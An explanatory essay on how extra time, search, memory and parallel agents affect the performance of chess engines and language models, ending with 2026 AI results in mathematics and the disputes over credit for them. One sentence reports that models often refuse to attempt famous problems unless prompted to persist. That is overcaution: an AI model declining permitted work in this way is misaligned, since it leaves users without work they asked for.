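*Doubling of time control*, a 2016 forum thread, reports the results of games in which the chess program Komodo 9.3 played itself, with one side given twice as much time. The table adds up the gains over eight doublings.

| Time, compared with the start | Gain from the last doubling | Total gain |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 144 Elo | 144 |
| 4 times | 133 | 277 |
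| 8 times | 112 | 389 |
| 16 times | 101 | 490 |
| 32 times | 93 | 583 |
| 64 times | 73 | 656 |
| 128 times | 59 | 715 |
| 256 times | 51 | 766 |

The first doubling gives the slower side about 70 per cent of the points, but the last gives it only 57 per cent. Blass (2026) writes in *I wonder what is the thinking game that engines earn most elo* that a doubling used to add about 70 Elo points but now adds almost none to the best programs. Another forum member replied that if this were always true, one could absurdly keep halving the time without any loss. Both can be right if the best programs already play nearly perfectly at normal time limits and would get much worse only at very short ones.

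Part of the shrinkage comes from chess itself. Two nearly perfect players draw most of their games, so neither can get far ahead in points. A better measure is how much extra time a weak program needs to match a strong one. *Useful data*, a page of test results for the program Stockfish, compares version 14, from 2021, with version 17, from 2024. The older version needs about 6 times as long to play equally well in games where each side has about ten seconds, and about 16 times as long in games of about a minute. Extra time is therefore a worse substitute for a better program in the longer games, even though version 17's lead with ordinary openings is smaller there, at 72 Elo points compared with 108 in the shorter games.

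The same pattern in ratings holds over a longer period. Computer Chess Index (2026) rates Stockfish 18 above Stockfish 9, which dates from 2018, by 470 points in short games but by only 268 in very long ones.

Better programs also search more selectively. *Useful data* reports a test in which Stockfish 17 examined about 9 million positions to look 32 steps ahead from the opening position, while Stockfish 10 examined about 243 million. To look 49 steps ahead, Stockfish 10 needed 338 times as many positions as Stockfish 17. Stockfish 17 searched as if it had only about 1.65 options at each step. By the search-depth formula, a thousandfold speed-up would let it look about 14 steps further, compared with two for a player who considers all 30 or so legal moves. The counts exaggerate the improvement a little, because newer versions skip more sequences of moves on the way to the same nominal depth.

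### The same network with and without search

A chess network can choose a move in a single pass, much as a grandmaster recognises a good move at a glance. It can also guide a search that plays out promising moves and replies and assesses the resulting positions. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) compares the two. Without search, the network had an Elo rating of 1658, about the level of a club player. With 100,000 searches per move, which took under five seconds on a consumer graphics card, the same network reached 3251. By the Elo formula, the version without search should score about one point in 9,600 games against the version with search.

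This huge gain came from time alone, since the network's knowledge did not change. But most of it came early, and the final tenfold increase in searches added only 137 points. The researchers also trained a much smaller network to imitate the large one. With 100,000 searches, the small network reached 2873, about 240 points below the large one with 10,000. Its last tenfold increase in searches had added 176 points. Even if every further tenfold increase added as much, the small network would need about 23 times as many searches to catch up, which is more than 200 times as many as the large network used. A small network runs faster, so the difference in actual time would be smaller.

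Other networks play well without any search. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Google DeepMind, 2024) describes one that reached a rating of 2895 in fast online games against people. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) notes that the same network was rated only 2299 in a tournament against other programs. Part of the gap comes from the different opponents, since an Elo rating measures strength relative to other players in the same group. For comparison, *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) lists Stockfish at 3652 on a rating list for programs.

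These networks learned from programs that search. DeepMind's network learned to predict Stockfish's assessments, so Stockfish had already done the time-consuming search that the network skips during play. Grandmasters do something similar when they study a position for hours and later recognise it in seconds. A mind that thought faster could also practise more in the same number of years, so comparing fast and slow games probably understates how much speed would help over a career.

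### Longer reasoning in language models

A language model writes text in tokens, each a word or part of one, and does roughly the same amount of computation for each. A model that has to answer a hard question immediately therefore has little chance to work out the answer. If it writes out intermediate steps first, it can do more computation and use the results of earlier steps in later ones.

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained to write long chains of reasoning before answering. OpenAI's *Learning to Reason with LLMs* reports o1's results on the AIME, a 15-question mathematics exam for strong American school students. The earlier model GPT-4o solved 12 per cent of the problems, and o1 solved 74 per cent with one attempt per problem. When o1 made 64 attempts at each problem and gave the most common answer, it solved 83 per cent. With 1,000 attempts and a separate scoring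 system to choose among them, it solved 93 per cent. The rise from 12 to 74 per cent came from better training as well as extra time, because GPT-4o would not have done nearly as well just by writing more.

*s1: Simple test-time scaling* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) isolates the effect of time better. Whenever the model produced its signal to stop reasoning, the researchers replaced it with the word "Wait", which often led the model to check its work and correct a mistake. This raised its score on 30 AIME problems from 50 to 57 per cent, or about two more problems. The gains then levelled off, and forcing the model to continue too many times sent it into repetitive loops.

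Extra reasoning can make answers worse. Gema and colleagues showed this in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) by adding irrelevant details to simple questions. In one, the model is told that a person has an apple and an orange, with a 61 per cent chance that they are of particular varieties, and must say how many fruits the person has. Some models got such questions wrong more often when they reasoned for longer, because they tried to use the irrelevant details.

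### The right answer among the wrong ones

A model can also make many separate attempts at a problem. In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), Brown and colleagues tested this on 300 real software bugs, using each project's own tests to check the repairs. An open model fixed 15.9 per cent of the bugs with one attempt at each and 56 per cent with 250 attempts at each.

If the model had had a 15.9 per cent chance of fixing every bug on each attempt, 250 attempts would have fixed practically all of them, according to the repeated-attempt formula. Its chances must therefore have differed greatly from bug to bug. For most of the 44 per cent it never fixed, its chance on each attempt was probably below about 1 in 80, and for some it may have been zero.

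The tests identified successful repairs automatically, but Brown and colleagues had no such checker for competition mathematics problems. A small model produced the right answer at least once for 82.9 per cent of the problems in 100 attempts, and for 98.4 per cent in 10,000. But with the best method they tried for choosing an answer, the score rose only from 40.5 to 41.4 per cent. The model had produced a right answer to nearly every problem, and the selection methods missed more than half of them. Some of those answers may have been lucky guesses, which would make the gap look larger than it is.

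Voting fails when the model gives a wrong answer more often than the right one. Suppose the right answer is 12, and the model gives 12 in 5 per cent of its attempts and 14 in 30 per cent. After 20 attempts, 12 might win by chance. After 10,000 attempts, 14 will have about 3,000 votes and 12 about 500, so more attempts make the wrong answer more certain to win.

Training can make the right answer more common. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025), Yue and colleagues compared models before and after training that rewarded correct answers. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models solved more problems at least once when given hundreds of attempts. The training seems to have made good answers more likely without adding new ones, and to have lost some rare but correct approaches. *ProRL* (Liu and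 colleagues, 2025) found that much longer training could produce solutions to problems that the original model failed on every attempt. Both results can be right, since they concern different amounts and kinds of training.

A reliable checker removes the problem of choosing among a model's attempts. DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a 2025 model, writes proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. It proved 82.4 per cent of 244 test problems with 32 attempts at each, and 88.9 per cent with 8,192. Making 256 times as many attempts solved only about 16 more problems. Since the checker would accept any correct proof, the slow step by then was finding the idea for a proof.

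A model can also learn to do the checking itself. DeepSeekMath-V2, from November 2025, grades proofs written in ordinary mathematical prose and uses the grades to choose and improve its own. With many attempts, it scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a very hard competition for university students in which the best human score was 90. The extra time worked well because the model had also become better at judging proofs.

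### Larger contexts, searches and notes

A language model's context is the text it can use at one time, including the question and its own reasoning so far. The context is the closest thing the model has to working memory, although it can hold hundreds of pages. The model can also retrieve documents from a store, which adds the relevant passages to its context, or keep notes from one task to the next.

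Retrieval greatly improves accuracy on factual questions. On SimpleQA, OpenAI's test of short, obscure questions, GPT-4o answered 38 per cent correctly from memory and the much smaller GPT-4o mini about 9 per cent. *New tools for building agents* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that versions of the two models with web search scored 90 and 88 per cent, which cut the larger model's lead from about 29 percentage points to 2. The smaller model could look up the facts it didn't know, as the mathematician with the implant could.

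Search can also help with harder questions. Moonshot AI reported in 2025 that its model Kimi K2 Thinking correctly answered 23.9 per cent of the questions on Humanity's Last Exam, a test written by experts in many fields, and 44.9 per cent when it could use tools. The tools included web search and a way to run programs, so retrieval accounts for only part of the gain. Some of the questions also depend more on specialised facts than on original reasoning.

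A larger context window helps a language model less than its size suggests. In *NoLiMa* (2025), Modarressi and colleagues hid one relevant sentence in a long text. For example, the text says that Yuki lives next to the Semperoper, and the question is which character has been to Dresden. The sentence and the question share no words, so the model has to connect them by knowing that the Semperoper is an opera house in Dresden. GPT-4o answered 99.3 per cent of such questions correctly in short texts but 69.7 per cent in texts of 32,000 tokens, which is far below its limit. A mathematician has to make the same kind of connection to recognise a useful lemma under an unfamiliar name.

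*Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (Du and colleagues, 2025) shows that adding irrelevant text makes language models worse at answering mathematics, programming and other questions, even when they can recite all the relevant information perfectly. Performance fell by 13.9 to 85 per cent. It also fell when the researchers added blank space instead of irrelevant text.

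Agents, which are models that carry out long tasks by themselves, can deal with this by clearing out old material and writing down what matters. In *Managing context on the Claude Developer Platform*, Anthropic (2025) tested both methods on its own set of long search tasks. Clearing old results from the context improved performance by 29 per cent, and adding a file for notes raised the improvement to 39 per cent. Most of the benefit therefore came from removing information, which gives some support to Borges's view of forgetting.

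Notes can store methods as well as facts. *Dynamic Cheatsheet* (Suzgun and colleagues, 2025) let models keep useful methods between problems without further training. In the Game of 24, the player combines four numbers with ordinary arithmetic to make 24. GPT-4o initially solved about 10 per cent of these puzzles. It then wrote a short program that tried every combination, and saving and reusing that program raised its success rate to 99 per cent. Keeping notes on methods raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score on the 2024 AIME problems from 23 to 50 per cent.

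The smaller models in the study gained much less because they seldom found a method worth saving. In addition, the same program can solve most puzzles in the Game of 24, whereas the mathematician's next conjecture may need a different approach from her last.

### When time or memory can replace a better model

Extra time can sometimes let a small model beat a much larger one. In 2024 Snell and colleagues gave a small model more computation for each mathematics question and compared it to a model about 14 times larger. The small model could do better on questions it already had a reasonable chance of solving, but extra time helped little with the hardest ones. A 2025 paper, *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?*, reported that a model with one billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network, beat one with 405 billion on a set of 500 mathematics problems. The small model made many attempts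 and another trained model scored its steps, so much of the judgement came from the second model. The large model had only one attempt.

Extra time may also not help until there is enough of it. Blass imagines a game that ends after 20 moves, in which working out who has won takes 24 hours. A program given two hours instead of one would play no better, because it still couldn't tell a winning position from a losing one, but a program a hundred times faster could play very well. So if a program doesn't improve when its time is doubled, that is only weak evidence that more speed would never help.

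A mathematician can make fairly good use of extra time because she can usually tell whether a finished proof works, and a program such as Lean can check it for her. If only one in every 10,000 of her ideas were good, a much faster brain could help her find and recognise it. Somebody choosing a foreign policy might also think of 10,000 plans in an afternoon, but would have no comparable way to find out which one was right.

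## New results from AI in mathematics and research

Language models are a natural test of what a huge memory can do, because they have absorbed far more writing than anyone could read. In Marginal Revolution's *Dwarkesh's Question* (2025), Dwarkesh Patel asked why models that had memorised almost all human knowledge had not made "a single new connection that has led to a discovery". He thought that even a moderately intelligent person who knew so much would notice, for example, that two things cause the same symptom and that this suggests a cure. The economist Tyler Cowen, who posted the question, had joked in 2023 that the models probably had made such connections but nobody had asked them, though he was less sure by 2025.

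In *LLM Daydreaming*, the essayist Gwern suggested two explanations that year. One is that a model's network stays fixed after training, so it cannot learn from its own work. Gwern compares this to amnesia, and knows of nobody with severe amnesia who has produced a major new idea. The other is that a model thinks only when somebody gives it a task, while a person's mind keeps working in the background and sometimes comes up with an idea about something else.

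Gwern proposed a program that would pick two facts at random from a store, ask one model to look for a connection and ask another whether the result was interesting. The program would add good ideas to the store so that they could be combined again. Nearly all pairs would be useless, and Gwern guesses that the search could make a model up to 20 times as expensive to run. A store of a million facts contains about 500 billion pairs. A person who spent one second on each would need nearly 16,000 years, and a mind running ten thousand times faster would still need about 19 months. Finding a theorem would probably take more than one second per pair.

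In 2026, AI systems solved a series of famous mathematical problems, some by making the kind of connection Patel had asked about. In a few cases, there is enough evidence to see roughly where the idea came from.

### The unit distance problem

In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Points in a row give *n* − 1 such pairs, and a square grid gives about 2*n*. Erdős found that a suitably scaled grid does slightly better, and conjectured that no arrangement could do much better. OpenAI (2026) announced in May that one of its internal models had disproved the conjecture. For infinitely many values of *n*, the model's arrangements have at least *n*<sup>1+*δ*</sup> pairs, where *δ* is a fixed positive number. The mathematician Will Sawin then showed that *δ* can be 0.014.

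Erdős's grid corresponds to the Gaussian integers, the numbers of the form *a* + *bi*, where *a* and *b* are whole numbers and *i* is the square root of −1. Other number systems have richer symmetries, so they might give more unit distances. In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026), written by nine mathematicians who had studied the proof, Sawin explains that the obvious approach, taking more and more points from a single number system, fails because the number of unit distances grows no faster than in Erdős's grid, whichever system one picks. The model instead kept the size limit on the points fixed and used a sequence of increasingly complicated number systems.

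OpenAI had not trained the model specifically for mathematics, and gave it this problem as part of a collection of Erdős's problems. The model produced the mathematical argument in one go, and outside mathematicians checked it. Arul Shankar, one of the nine, read the model's recorded reasoning. The model spent most of its effort looking for a counterexample, went quickly through ideas from many fields, and became methodical once it reached the right one.

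Thomas Bloom, another of the nine, thinks people missed the construction because finding it required an unlikely combination. A good mathematician had to spend a lot of time on the problem, try to disprove something Erdős believed, persist with other number systems, and know the right part of number theory. Jacob Tsimerman had come close. He had looked for a counterexample and thought of using increasingly complicated number systems, but found this "a very scary dynamic" that takes a lot of time and often fails.

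Tsimerman's experience is good evidence for the value of speed. He had something close to the key idea but did not pursue it, partly because working it out would have taken a long time. A mathematician who could have explored it in an afternoon might well have found the proof. Melanie Matchett Wood believes that a group with the right expertise would have found the counterexample if someone had brought them together to look for one, but nobody had a particular reason to.

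### The Jacobian conjecture

A polynomial map turns a list of numbers into another list using only addition and multiplication. Its Jacobian determinant measures how much the map stretches or shrinks space near each point. If the determinant is a constant other than zero, the output and the rough location of the input are enough to work out the input exactly. The Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939, is that the output alone is then enough.

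On 19 July 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture that the company's model Claude Fable 5 had helped to find. Roytburg (2026), in *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’*, reports that the mathematician Akhil Mathew had suggested the problem to Alpöge. The counterexample is a map that takes three numbers to three numbers. Its Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, yet it sends three different points to the same point. Anyone who knows some algebra can check this by hand. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, also verified it by computer within about a day.

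Terence Tao concludes in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (What's new, 2026) that brute force was highly unlikely to find the example. The Columbia mathematician Andrew Blumberg was unimpressed by the result, saying in The Next Web's *An AI just broke an 87-year-old maths problem* that there are a lot of polynomials, and that checking them all is hard for people but not for machines. But for a map of this degree to have a constant determinant, 1,329 coefficients have to cancel out (Tao's post gives 1,299, which is incorrect). The map's three polynomials have only 120 adjustable coefficients each, or 360 in total, which is far too few to expect so many cancellations by chance.

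Even if each of the 360 coefficients could only be −1, 0 or 1, there would be about 6 × 10<sup>171</sup> maps to check. A machine can check any one of them quickly, as Blumberg says, but it could not check them all, so the model, the people prompting it or both must have narrowed the search.

Tao also describes a geometric explanation that came after the discovery. Multiplying (*x* − 1) by (*x* − 2)(*x* − 3) gives the same cubic as multiplying (*x* − 2) by (*x* − 1)(*x* − 3), or (*x* − 3) by (*x* − 1)(*x* − 2), so three different pairs have the same product. But anyone who knows the product and roughly which pair produced it can identify the pair, so the multiplication is reversible locally but not globally. The rest of the construction turns this into a map on ordinary three-dimensional space. As with the colours on the chessboard, the main idea is simple once pointed out.

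It is unclear whether the model thought of it this way. Arno van den Essen, who has worked on the conjecture since 1985, could not see how the example had come about. His paper *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026) then showed that elementary mathematics could have led to one without AI. The Next Web reported that, according to an OpenAI researcher, one of the company's internal models had found essentially the same counterexample on its own. If so, the discovery was probably not a fluke.

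### After 650 failed ideas

*Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a third result in more detail. A staff member who was not a mathematician asked an unreleased version of Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis is that certain zeros of a function connected with the prime numbers all lie on one line. Mathematicians had shown that at least 41.6 per cent of them do.

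Claude first tried 650 ideas, and none worked. The staff member told it to try again, and it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 copies of itself. Two of these developed the key ideas, 13 contributed to them, and 30 tried to develop new ideas but failed. Another 13 checked the arguments, and two helped write the paper. The result left the hypothesis open but raised the proven share of zeros on the line from 41.6 to 67.2 per cent. Two of Anthropic's mathematicians checked the proof, and Claude helped produce a version that a computer could verify.

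The new bound came from combining recent work by Baluyot, Goldston, Suriajaya and Turnage-Butterbaugh with a 2000 paper by Bombieri. This is very close to what Patel had in mind. Claude presumably knew much of this literature during its 650 failures too, so having both in memory was not enough. In Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem*, the mathematician James Maynard says the problem needed "a new real idea" and that the result seems to provide one.

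Claude wrote 31 million tokens in the two sessions, or about 23 million words at roughly three-quarters of a word per token. This took Claude days, but a typist working at 120 words per minute would need more than 3,200 hours, or over a year and a half of full-time work, just to type it. Depth mattered as well as the number of attempts. The first session produced 650 ideas and no result, while the second succeeded after the agents had worked in much greater depth.

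### A new equation for focusing waves

In 1991 the mathematician Christopher Sogge conjectured that waves can focus very strongly only for a short time, so at a typical moment they focus much less strongly than in the worst case. This local smoothing conjecture implies several other famous conjectures. 杨 (2026) reports in *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题* that OpenAI's models proved it on 18 October 2026 and produced a computer-checked version the next day.

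The key to the proof was a new auxiliary differential equation that does not appear in the conjecture. Finding it looks more like thinking of the colours on the chessboard than like looking up a known fact. In May, by contrast, OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck said in Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* that the unit distance model "did not invent something fundamentally new". Mathematicians have had only a few weeks to study the October proof, so it is too early to say how original the equation is. In *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, OpenAI calls its new manuscripts a form of raw research data, which still has to be turned into understanding.

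### Speed and scale, or better judgement?

One explanation for these results is that the models already had decent ideas and now have enough time to try them. Several of the results took an enormous amount of work.

| Result | Agents | Hours | Equivalent for one person working 2,000 hours a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cycle double cover conjecture | Up to 64 | At least 8 | About 3 months |
| Zeros of the zeta function, second session | About 60 | About 36 | About 1 year |
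| Singularity in the Euler equations | Nearly 100 | About 50 | About 2.5 years |
| Singularity in the Navier-Stokes equations | About 10,000 | 88 | About 440 years |

The last column is only a rough guide because it counts every agent as working the whole time and an hour of an agent's work as equal to an hour of a person's.

The first result concerns loops in networks. Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture* reports that the proof needed surprisingly few new ideas, and that the prompt told the model to work for at least eight hours before giving up. Without such encouragement, models often refuse to try famous problems because people have failed to solve them. Some of the recent progress may therefore come from models working longer on problems, which earlier models could have done but didn't.

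The Navier-Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. OpenAI's agents proved that an idealised fluid obeying them can develop a point where it moves infinitely fast. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* puts the cost at several million dollars, but traces the strategy to the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. They had shown how to combine infinitely many well-behaved flows into one with a singularity, but the force driving the fluid was not smooth enough. The agents seem to have overcome that remaining obstacle. They also had a kind of hint, because OpenAI began the effort after hearing rumours that somebody had solved two problems of the same rank, according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

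In Alon and colleagues' paper, the mathematician Timothy Gowers offers a way to measure how much such hints matter. He suggests judging the difficulty of a proof by the shortest set of hints that would let experts reconstruct it. If the hints are *k* bits long and the experts then need time *t*, the difficulty is roughly 2<sup>*k*</sup> + *t*, because somebody without hints could try all 2<sup>*k*</sup> possibilities. "Look for a counterexample" might take only one bit to write down, but it is worth more if nobody expects one. To someone who gave the unit distance conjecture a 1 per cent chance of being false, the hint would be worth about 6.6 bits.

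A mind running a million times faster gains only about 20 bits, as in the earlier table for two options per step. Gowers thinks the unit distance proof needed a fairly short set of hints, but Larry Guth and Nets Katz's proof of a closely related conjecture would have needed a much longer one. For a proof that needed 100 bits, a solver would have to be better at guessing which hints are worth trying.

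The other explanation for the 2026 results is that training has improved this kind of judgement. The 2025 models already had enormous memories, and forcing one to reason for longer raised its exam score only slightly before the gains levelled off. Tao's count also makes it implausible that a blind search found the Jacobian counterexample. But nobody has run a 2025 model with 10,000 agents for 88 hours on the same prompts, which would be the fairest way to separate the two explanations.

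Published successes are also weak evidence of how often a model's ideas work. In August 2026 OpenAI announced solutions to ten open problems, at a cost of less than $2,000 each. Willison (2026) points out that the company did not say how many problems it had spent that much on without success. Zvi reports in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* that the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown acknowledged the company had tried other major problems and failed. If it had tried 1,000 problems at $2,000 each to solve ten, each solution would in effect have cost $200,000, and the models' judgement would look much less impressive.

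Both explanations are probably partly right. The models' judgement had to improve enough to give them a reasonable chance of a good idea, and scale then turned that chance into results. This matches the earlier calculation, in which speed helped most when each attempt had a small but realistic chance of success.

### Choosing experiments

*TasteVal*, which Jaffe and Sherburn published in October 2026, tests judgement more directly. It consists of eight open-ended tasks in AI research. The person or model being tested designs experiments and draws conclusions. The same coding agent runs the experiments for everyone, so differences in programming skill or typing speed should matter little.

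Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts and compared AI models with the best human attempt at each task. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5.5 used computing power for experiments 2.3 times as efficiently, so it could get equally far with about 43 per cent as much. The researchers also found that the best models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025, which amounts to a roughly tenfold rise by October. This suggests that the best models of December 2025 were about a quarter as efficient as the best human attempts.

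This is good evidence that models have become better at choosing what to try. It also partly answers Kelly's objection that fast minds have to wait for slow experiments, because a mind that chooses well needs fewer experiments. But there were only eight tasks, all in AI research, where experiments run on computers.

Thinking speed may also contribute to the result. Because the comparison is based on computing power spent on experiments, a model could do well by thinking for a very long time before each one. The extra thinking would look like better judgement, and might be just as useful. Somebody who considers 200 possible experiments before running one will often choose better than somebody who considers three, if they can tell which of the 200 is best.

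### More hypotheses than people can test

If AI makes ideas easier to produce, scientists may end up with more than they can use. In *AI in Science* (2026), Codreanu and colleagues surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. Respondents said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. About 41 per cent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25 per cent said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is moving to later stages of research, such as testing and checking.

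This counts against the claim that forming ideas is always the slow step, since for many of these scientists it apparently no longer is. Progress can also speed up while the backlog grows. Suppose a laboratory used to think of 10 hypotheses a month and test all of them, and AI raises these numbers to 20 and 12. The laboratory then tests more than before, but its backlog grows by eight a month.

However, the survey counts hypotheses without measuring how good they are. Anyone can list many possible causes of a disease, but finding the actual cause is difficult. If most of the new hypotheses are poor, good ideas are as scarce as before and scientists have more to read through. The figures are also estimates by the scientists themselves, who may not accurately remember how many untested ideas they had before they used AI.

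Computers can check many proofs, which makes a backlog less of a problem, but mathematicians still have to understand the results. In August 2026 Alpöge announced that the six-dimensional sphere has a complex structure, settling another famous question. He had used Claude to write the paper, which is nearly 100 pages long, and the geometer Mohammed Abouzaid complained to Quanta Magazine that it was poorly written. If a machine produces such papers faster than people can read them, reading becomes the bottleneck.

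### Who found the enzyme?

In September 2026 Anthropic said that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence that biologists use to edit genes. This would be another example of scale, since the agents' combined hours equal about ten years of full-time work for one person.

Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, then called the discovery "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. CNN's *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026) reports that he did not allege deliberate copying but thought it likelier that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic had told The New York Times that Claude is not trained on users' conversations and that its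 biology team cannot see them.

If the agents found the system without help, this is evidence that they can form ideas in biology. If people told them where to look, it mostly shows that they can search quickly. If the idea came from the Copenhagen team, the agents retrieved it. The two groups may also have made the same discovery independently, as often happens in science when both have the same data. The finished result looks the same in every case, so only a full record of the instructions and the search could show which explanation is right.

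The Navier-Stokes proof led to a similar dispute. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had been working with Alpöge on closely related problems, partly using OpenAI's models. Quanta Magazine reports that Buckmaster appeared to suggest that OpenAI's researchers or agents might have benefited from that work. As more scientists discuss unfinished ideas with AI systems, it will probably become harder to find clear examples of AI systems producing ideas without human help.

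### Finding a question worth asking

People, including Erdős and Sogge, posed nearly all the problems in this section. They had stated them precisely, and decades of attention had shown that the problems were worth solving. Bloom had put the unit distance problem on a list of the top ten Erdős problems a month before the model solved it. The models therefore started with a good deal of human judgement about which problems mattered. Artists and scientists often have to find the problem themselves, and the solution can depend heavily on which one they choose.

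Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London told Roytburg that machines are "abysmal" at asking questions, because their questions are boring, obviously true or obviously false. But Gowers guesses that AI will soon become good at asking interesting questions, formulating definitions and building theories. Anthropic's zeta result is a small step in that direction. Claude was told to attack the Riemann hypothesis and sensibly chose to work on the share of zeros on the line instead, though it didn't come up with that question, which mathematicians had been working on for decades.

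The distinction is less clear within a problem. The unit distance model looked for a counterexample and changed the number system instead of the size of the grid, which meant pursuing questions that few people had taken seriously. A long proof contains many such choices, and a system that makes them well may already have much of the skill that Buzzard finds missing.

Training a model to choose its own problems is harder than training it to solve them, because no program like Lean can check whether a question is worth asking. Many of Erdős's problems proved valuable largely because of the methods people developed while failing to solve them, and that value took decades to become clear. A faster machine could work through the consequences of its own question sooner, but it would still have to judge whether any were interesting.
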